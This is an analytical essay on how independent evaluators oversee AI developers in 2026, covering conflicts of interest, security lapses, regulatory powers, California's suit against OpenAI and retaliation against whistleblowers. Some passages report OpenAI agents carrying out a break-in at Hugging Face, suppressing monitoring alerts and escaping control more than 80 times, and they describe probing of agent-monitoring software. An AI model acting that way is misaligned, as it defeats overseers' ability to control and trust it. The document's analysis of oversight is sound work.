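SecureBio's evaluation of OpenAI's Astra illustrates how little bargaining power evaluators have. SecureBio disclosed that it received four business days before the release, although OpenAI had agreed to five. SecureBio cut back what it tested. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

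### Accenture's business with Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture have had a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. NPR says the partnership's purpose is to get more businesses to use Anthropic's tools, and found no mention of the potential conflict of interest in either company's press release.

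A harsh report by Faculty could therefore hurt a product that another part of Accenture helps to sell. Even if Faculty's staff are honest, their employer has a financial stake in both the evaluations and the sales. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on 18 September with its conditions for embedded evaluation. More than 200 researchers have since signed it, according to Reuters. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators:

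- not be owned or governed by frontier developers
- have no other significant commercial business with them
- accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings.

Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic appears to break the condition on other commercial business. Anthropic's payments to Accenture don't clearly break any of the conditions, which allow a company to pay an evaluator as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This leaves a large gap in the conditions, because the hope of another contract can make an auditor lenient, as happened in Gujarat.

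The Forum's members would also benefit from a rule that kept large consulting firms out of their field. That is a reason to examine their conflicts of interest as closely as Accenture's, though the rule may still be right.

### Conflicts that the evaluators' own rules miss

The social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman makes the most detailed criticism in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), where he argues that the Forum's members are closely tied to the AI industry through their donors and staff. For example, Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, was a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of Guidelight, another Forum member, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

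Bak-Coleman's second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), criticises AEF-1, which METR staff helped to write. He argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that it requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them.

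Most of these gaps would be easy to close. An evaluator could publish each reviewer's jobs and shareholdings for the past few years, and bar reviewers from joining the company for a year afterwards. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is much harder to address, because an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be polite even if none of its staff have ever owned shares in the company.

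Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, would help start. Evaluators would then depend less on any single company. But Duflo and colleagues' doubt about central payment applies here too, because each developer could still choose a lenient evaluator.

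### Why skilled reviewers come from the companies

Few people have trained a frontier model or run the systems that monitor one, and most of them learned how at a handful of companies. A reviewer who has worked at one of these companies knows which records should exist and can tell when an answer is evasive, but may also have friends there, own shares in the company or hope to return.

Private and government evaluators both recruit from AI companies. METR's senior economist, Tom Cunningham, came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who became UK AISI's chief scientist, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A complete ban on former employees would make reviewers more independent but probably less able to find problems.

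One compromise is to have former OpenAI staff review Anthropic and former Anthropic staff review OpenAI. That would suit the public better than the companies, which already worry that evaluators will carry secrets to their rivals. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would be a considerable burden for METR, which has a small staff and compares risks across companies.

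Government institutes also have scientific expertise, which they have used to criticise private evaluators. In July 2025 UK AISI reviewed tests for "scheming", where a model secretly pursues its own aims. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the institute found many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses or control conditions. The institute compared them with 1970s research on sign language in apes, in which excited researchers read too much into chimpanzees' behaviour. Apollo specialises in this sort of test, so the criticism applied to some of the best-known private work.

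This suggests that government evaluators can have expertise too. It also shows how official research can become political. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, used the review to argue that such tests were "effectively designed to grab headlines".

### Keeping the companies' secrets

A company has good reason to ask whether an evaluator can keep its information confidential. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). It also gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", that staff use even among themselves. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its answers.

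METR nevertheless had two security failures in the spring of 2026. In March, an attacker stole the access key after getting into an app that a researcher had built largely with AI and put on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the app had switched off its login check. In May, METR accidentally exposed a way to search a database containing some output from unreleased models. An outside security researcher reported the exposure. Attackers had been probing METR's systems at the time, but METR found no evidence that they had taken any sensitive information in either incident.

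An outside auditor had already examined METR's security controls, according to METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025). The audit covered the platform where METR runs its evaluations, but the March break-in started elsewhere. METR has since hired a security lead.

Governments have security clearances, secure buildings and laws against leaking, which a small nonprofit can't match. But they are also attractive targets for hackers. In 2015 the US government disclosed the theft of personnel records on more than 21 million people. METR deserves credit for publishing an account of its own failures, which helps companies judge the risk of giving it access.

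### Powers to demand evidence

In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Through the AI Office, it can require a developer to provide documents or give access to a model for evaluation. It can fine a company that refuses or gives a misleading answer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. METR, a private evaluator, has no such powers, so when Anthropic withheld information from it, METR could only report this to its readers.

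The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An official confirmed it to Reuters on 30 September 2026. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. If so, METR's report on the break-in can't have prompted it. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, and go to court if a company refuses. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so its early leverage comes mainly from the evidence it can obtain and the orders it can seek.

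### California's suit against OpenAI

California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. In the 31-page complaint, he accuses the company of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

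IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two legal claims in the suit. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models. With this kind of claim, a state can sue a company for deceiving customers with a false voluntary promise of careful testing, even if the company had no legal duty to make the promise.

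The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. California's courts have treated lead paint as a public nuisance, but it had already poisoned children. Bonta's case relies partly on harm that rogue agents might do in the future, which may be harder to prove.

The state wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be:

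80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That penalty would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could reach a far larger sum by counting violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalty.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports published since the incident, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

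### Whether private findings fed into the suit

The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack, the same figure METR gives. Press accounts of the complaint don't mention METR as a source, and Bonta's office may have taken the number from OpenAI. METR may still have had some influence, because OpenAI (2026) had said that the assessment by METR and Redwood Research would inform its own technical report. METR says its president, Chris Painter, also gave written testimony on the incident directly to the US Senate on 30 September.

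Much of the rest of the complaint seems to rely on OpenAI's own admissions. Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The figure of more than 80 incidents also came from OpenAI. Bonta's office subpoenaed the company in October, but it is unclear whether the subpoena produced that figure.

In reply to the suit, OpenAI's spokesman also cited the private evaluators' independent reports as evidence of good conduct. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* warns about this, arguing that evaluators, including METR, Apollo and UK AISI, have ended up helping the AI companies. In this case the evaluation helped both sides, because it documented the attack more thoroughly than outsiders could have and let OpenAI say that it had opened itself to scrutiny.

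### Who pressed harder

METR and Redwood were the first to publish a report, about six weeks after the break-in and 82 days before California sued. Reuters reported that they had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. In October they published a second study, for which a researcher from each organisation spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the software that monitors OpenAI's agents.

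Bonta was much harsher, calling the break-in "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth ahead of safety. METR and Redwood stood by their findings, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted. METR also tells its staff to base any comments about developers on public information and to avoid sweeping judgements. A prosecutor can use a subpoena to get evidence without a developer's invitation.

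The federal government behaved more as the theory predicts. Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and most of what the government asked of them was voluntary. But Bonta sued OpenAI even though California had at least as much to lose. AI companies there attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta is elected separately from the governor, and voters' alarm about AI may have made the suit popular.

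So private monitors of AI are not generally more aggressive than governments. Private groups were quicker to publish technical detail, and The Midas Project, which had no access to lose, accused OpenAI months before any government did. But the groups that worked inside the companies were more restrained than California's attorney general, and none of them could have forced OpenAI to answer.

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission combine private skill with state power by appointing independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. METR already advises the AI Office on methods for assessing loss of control. If the Commission appointed METR to evaluate a model, the developer would risk a fine for refusing access and couldn't replace METR with a more lenient evaluator.

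## Evidence on retaliation against monitors and their sources

Retaliation means harming a monitor, or a person who gives it information, because of the monitoring. Monitors of both governments and AI developers have had reason to fear it. Some monitors of governments have gone to prison, and the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in worried that harsh words would discourage developers from inviting evaluators in. Expected retaliation raises the cost r in the inspection game, so a monitor needs stronger suspicions before it acts. The motive is usually hard to prove, because whoever retaliates nearly always gives another reason.

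### The Moscow Helsinki Group

In August 1975 the Soviet Union, the United States and 33 other countries signed the Helsinki Final Act, which included a promise to respect human rights. The act was a political commitment and not a treaty, so no court could enforce it. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to check whether the Soviet government kept its promise. They gathered complaints from political prisoners' families, religious believers and people the state would not let emigrate, and passed reports on these complaints to foreign embassies and journalists.

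Within nine months of the group's founding, the KGB, the Soviet security police, began arresting its members. It arrested Orlov and Alexander Ginzburg in February 1977 and Anatoly Shcharansky in March. Courts gave Orlov seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile for anti-Soviet agitation, Ginzburg eight years in a camp, and Shcharansky 13 years for treason. Other members emigrated. By September 1982 only three members were still free and in the country, and the authorities had opened a criminal case against one of them, the elderly lawyer Sofia Kalistratova. The group, which had issued 195 reports, then announced that it was stopping work. Anatoly Marchenko, another founder, died in custody in 1986.

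The Soviet government had shut down the Moscow Helsinki Group by 1982, and nobody can know what the group would have uncovered after that. But suppressing the group drew more attention to what it had already found. Western diplomats raised the prisoners' cases at follow-up conferences to the Helsinki accords, and in 1978 Americans founded Helsinki Watch, which grew into Human Rights Watch.

Former members and other activists revived the Moscow Helsinki Group in 1989. In January 2023 a Moscow court ruled that it had worked outside the region where it was registered and ordered it to close. This was a far milder measure than a treason trial, and much less likely to cause anger abroad.

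### Reprisals that the UN can count

The UN Secretary-General publishes a yearly report on reprisals against people who cooperate with the UN on human rights. The 2023 edition described threats and retaliation against at least 220 people and 25 organisations in 40 countries, compared with 42 countries in the 2022 edition.

These figures are certainly too low. The UN leaves out cases where the victim doesn't consent or where naming them might put them in more danger, and it never hears about many others. It also can't count people who stay silent because they expect punishment.

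For this reason, a fall in recorded reprisals can be a bad sign. Suppose that in one country 100 people contact the UN and the government punishes five of them. In another, only ten people dare to, and the government punishes three. The second country has fewer reprisals, but each person who makes contact faces six times the risk.

### When restrictions reduce criticism from abroad

Governments can also restrict whole groups at once, for example by banning foreign donations. International NGOs depend on local groups for much of their information, so these restrictions might protect a government from criticism abroad. *Silencing Their Critics* (Smidt, Perera, Mitchell and Bakke, 2021) tested this by comparing how many types of restriction governments imposed with how much international NGOs then shamed them, across many countries and over time. It also studied Egypt in detail to see how local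 groups responded.

Shaming increased after governments imposed a few restrictions. Local groups protested and found other ways to get information out. Once a government had imposed several types of restriction, local groups found it harder to adapt, and shaming fell. An average effect would hide most of this pattern because the relationship changes direction.

Foreign criticism may rise when a government imposes a few restrictions on NGOs because the government has also started abusing people more, and critics are responding to the abuse. The drop in criticism under many restrictions is harder to explain that way, since governments that impose many restrictions are unlikely to have less abuse to hide. The Moscow case fits both findings, since the first arrests made the group famous but continued arrests eventually ended its reports.

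### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Companies can dismiss the employees outside reviewers rely on, though they can't imprison them. OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

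The dismissals followed a search for the source of a leak. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing design secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, whom METR had hired to help analyse the agents' logs. Security officers asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. This account comes from Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

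Neither side disputes that Korbak's job included talking to METR, that researchers used Signal, or that Wang had access to an executive's email, but they disagree about what, if anything, was wrong with this.

| | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Outside contacts | They stayed within their jobs and never shared confidential information | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once |
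| Signal | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | Signal was not approved, but was not the only reason |
| The executive's email | Wang opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not the problem |
| The Astra leak | None of them was the source | It suspected them, but has not published what it found |
| Explanation given | Spoken, with nothing in writing | There was a further breach of trust, which it has not described |

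*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, sets out the researchers' defence. They write that the company was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read. He says he discussed this with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. The researchers add that the leak undermined his work towards an agreement.

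Korbak says he was told he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but not what he had said or when. In his post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning. He inferred this from the timing and the lack of any other explanation.

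In a statement on 9 October, OpenAI said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond the events in the letter (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The company told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

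Most of the dispute depends on a breach that OpenAI has not described. Almost any employer would dismiss researchers for giving away model designs, but dismissing them for using an unapproved app for contacts that were part of their jobs would look much more like a pretext. OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private. That is reasonable, but the policy leaves the researchers unable to answer the most serious charge against them. OpenAI's account of Wang's case is especially hard to follow. She says the company told her she was losing her job for repeatedly accessing the executive's email, yet its spokeswoman told the Journal that the access was not a problem.

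On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They requested answers by 13 November, but no reply seems to have become public.

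### Whether the dismissals frightened other staff

Dismissals can discourage employees from talking to evaluators even if the company had good grounds, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This account is second-hand and Korbak has a stake in the dispute, but employees who were afraid would be unlikely to say so publicly.

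The researchers asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help honest employees and make it easier to judge the next dismissal. An anonymous survey, run by someone other than the company, could measure how many employees would now withhold information from an evaluator.

The researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but the company signed an agreement with METR and three other assessors in November. Still, according to thezvi, those assessors have no access to Slack, where much of the company's internal discussion takes place, and can speak to only some of the staff.

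METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. This may have been ordinary discretion about another organisation's employees, but it also suggests that an evaluator can do little for its sources, because it doesn't employ them and needs the goodwill of the company that does.

The motive was also hard to establish in several earlier disputes at OpenAI. In April 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, cite her case as part of a pattern but admit that almost nobody can prove it was retaliation.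 They campaign for whistleblower protection, and a list of disputed dismissals at one large company isn't enough to estimate how often employees who raise concerns keep their jobs.

The evidence is clearer on agreements that stop people speaking, because the terms themselves penalise criticism and nobody has to guess at the motive. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, putting at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

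### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

OpenAI also used the courts against outside critics, though it gave a different reason. In 2025 it sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, NBC News reported that October. They included Encode, which campaigns for AI laws, and The Midas Project. The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal fight with Elon Musk, a co-founder who was suing to stop it from becoming a more conventional company.

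Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and that the company wanted to know who was funding it. Encode denied that Musk was funding it. The question was relevant, since a court might reasonably want to know whether a supposedly independent group was acting for one side. But Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that OpenAI had also demanded his private messages about California's SB 53, which seem unrelated to whether Musk funded Encode.

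Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said OpenAI had subpoenaed records of the group's contacts with journalists, congressional offices and former employees about OpenAI's restructuring. Handing over such records could expose people who had spoken in confidence. Johnston said that Musk had not funded the group, and that insurers had refused to cover it because of the subpoena.

A subpoena can punish a small group even if the company never accuses it of anything. OpenAI can pay lawyers to write broad demands more easily than a charity with a few employees can pay lawyers to resist them. The demands did not silence The Midas Project, which published its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex a few months later. But the group's continued output doesn't show whether its confidential sources became more cautious.

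Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas and said that doing so might put his career at risk. His criticism is some evidence for the company's claim that staff can disagree openly, but his remark about his career is evidence against it.

### Researchers who test models without permission

Many researchers test a company's public models without any contact with its staff. To find out whether a model will help someone build a weapon, they have to ask it to, which usually breaks the terms of service. The company can then suspend their accounts and could in principle sue them.

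In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked companies to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). Because companies can't easily tell from a few prompts whether someone is a researcher or a criminal, they suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, and giving anyone whose account is suspended a fair appeal.

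The technical promise matters more in practice. Suing an academic would be expensive and embarrassing for the company, but an automatic filter can stop a researcher from repeating an experiment and end the project overnight, even if nobody intends to punish the researcher.

Companies have responded only partly. According to the paper, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to academic work on model safety after seeing an early draft. Anthropic and OpenAI have since run programmes that pay people to break their safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 contest for finding ways around its biological safeguards let entrants test without fear of suspension, but they had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their findings and so could not publish freely. In January 2026 HackerOne, a firm that runs such programmes, published a standard safe harbour for AI research, but it protects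 researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it.

### When a reviewer softens a finding

An evaluator may change a report without being threatened. For example, it might find that a company's monitoring "failed" in a test, then write that the monitoring "could be strengthened". Readers could not tell from the published wording whether a colleague had persuaded the evaluator that the first version was unfair or the evaluator hoped to be invited back.

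Anthropic's arrangements for evaluators illustrate the incentive. The company is developing three levels of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the second level get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can remove some details. Only METR has the third level, which gives six of its staff company equipment, office space and access to most internal systems.

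SecureBio is at the lowest level, and Anthropic said it would consider giving it more access and freedom to publish after SecureBio finished its current review. It makes sense to try out a new evaluator before trusting it with more secrets, but SecureBio is now reviewing the company that will decide whether it moves up. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally. An evaluator that needs Anthropic's approval for its next project can more easily be financially independent of the company than operationally independent.

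METR's terms are better because Anthropic can't veto its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These terms prevent Anthropic from quietly changing a report, but they don't prevent METR from changing its own draft before Anthropic sees it.

Nobody seems to have measured how much AI evaluators soften their reports. The best direct evidence is METR and Redwood's admission that this concern influenced their Hugging Face report. The admission shows that the pressure affects careful people, but not how much it changed their conclusions.

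Research on stock market analysts has measured something similar. Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, studied whether American companies gave more information to analysts who recommended their shares. Before October 2000, analysts who became more favourable also tended to become more accurate at forecasting the company's profits. This pattern disappeared after a new rule banned companies from telling selected analysts important facts before telling everyone else. This suggests that managers had been rewarding favourable analysts with information, which gave analysts who knew about it a reason to make favourable recommendations.

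A similar study of AI evaluators would compare first drafts with published reports, or check whether companies renew access less often after harsh findings. It could also have a second team, which doesn't expect to be invited back, write a report from the same evidence. Too few reviews exist so far for reliable statistics, and the few that METR did without a developer's participation covered other companies' models. An evaluator could help by giving its first draft to a third party to release after a few years.

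### Which protections block which retaliation

Most protections cover one kind of retaliation and leave the others untouched.

| Retaliation | Best available protection | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing an employee who reports a danger | California's SB 53 | Few employees, few permitted recipients |
| Contracts that forbid criticism | SB 53, for protected reports | Criticism made to the press |
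| Tracing who spoke to an evaluator | Private interviews | Company checks before publication |
| Burdensome subpoenas | A judge can narrow or cancel them | The critic must pay a lawyer first |
| Suspending a researcher's account | A technical safe harbour | Companies adopt it voluntarily |
| Not inviting an evaluator back | Access that the company can't refuse | Rare outside the European Union |

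SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It protects them when they report reasonable concerns that the developer has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* notes that OpenAI's staff reportedly lacked a confidential way to share information during a 2024 investigation into Altman, a problem this channel addresses.

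The act also makes it easier for employees to challenge a company's stated motive for dismissing them. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. A company could not meet that burden by citing an unspecified breach of trust.

Whether SB 53 would help the three OpenAI researchers depends on which conversations led to their dismissal. Their warnings to managers about unreadable reasoning might count as protected reports, if they met the act's definition of danger. Korbak's conversations with METR almost certainly would not, because an outside evaluator isn't on the list of permitted recipients. The law therefore gives employees more protection for reporting to the attorney general than for answering an auditor's questions, even though companies have promised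 to let auditors question employees.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go somewhat further. It would cover independent contractors as well as employees, and also reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a specific danger, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed its passage in September 2026, but it was still pending in November. A Utah bill that would have given whistleblowers a right to sue failed in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), though the White House objected to the whole bill and not to the right to sue in particular.

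European law covers more people. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and their staff. An embedded evaluator may qualify, but only when reporting a breach of the law rather than of a voluntary commitment.

Contracts can give employees who speak to evaluators some protection against retaliation. METR has proposed that developers allow staff interviews without managers present. The company would then not learn who said what, which would make it hard to punish anyone. But this protection can fail when the evaluator publishes. Apollo, for instance, may have to ask OpenAI to confirm what employees said. If only four people knew a fact, OpenAI could then narrow the possible sources to those four. Evaluators could reduce this risk by interviewing many employees, including some with nothing to report, and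 by looking for a document that proves the same point.

An interview clause also needs to protect interviewees afterwards. It could state that answering an evaluator's questions never breaches confidentiality, and that the company will give written reasons to an independent person before dismissing anyone the evaluator interviewed. Even a company that distrusts its evaluator could accept the requirement to give reasons, since it could still dismiss people who had leaked its secrets.

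Independent funding stops a developer from bankrupting an evaluator by ending a contract, but it doesn't secure access. To remove the incentive to please the developer, someone else has to decide which evaluators get access and for how long. A fixed term of several years would reduce that incentive, because an evaluator could publish a harsh report in its first year and keep its access for the rest of the term.
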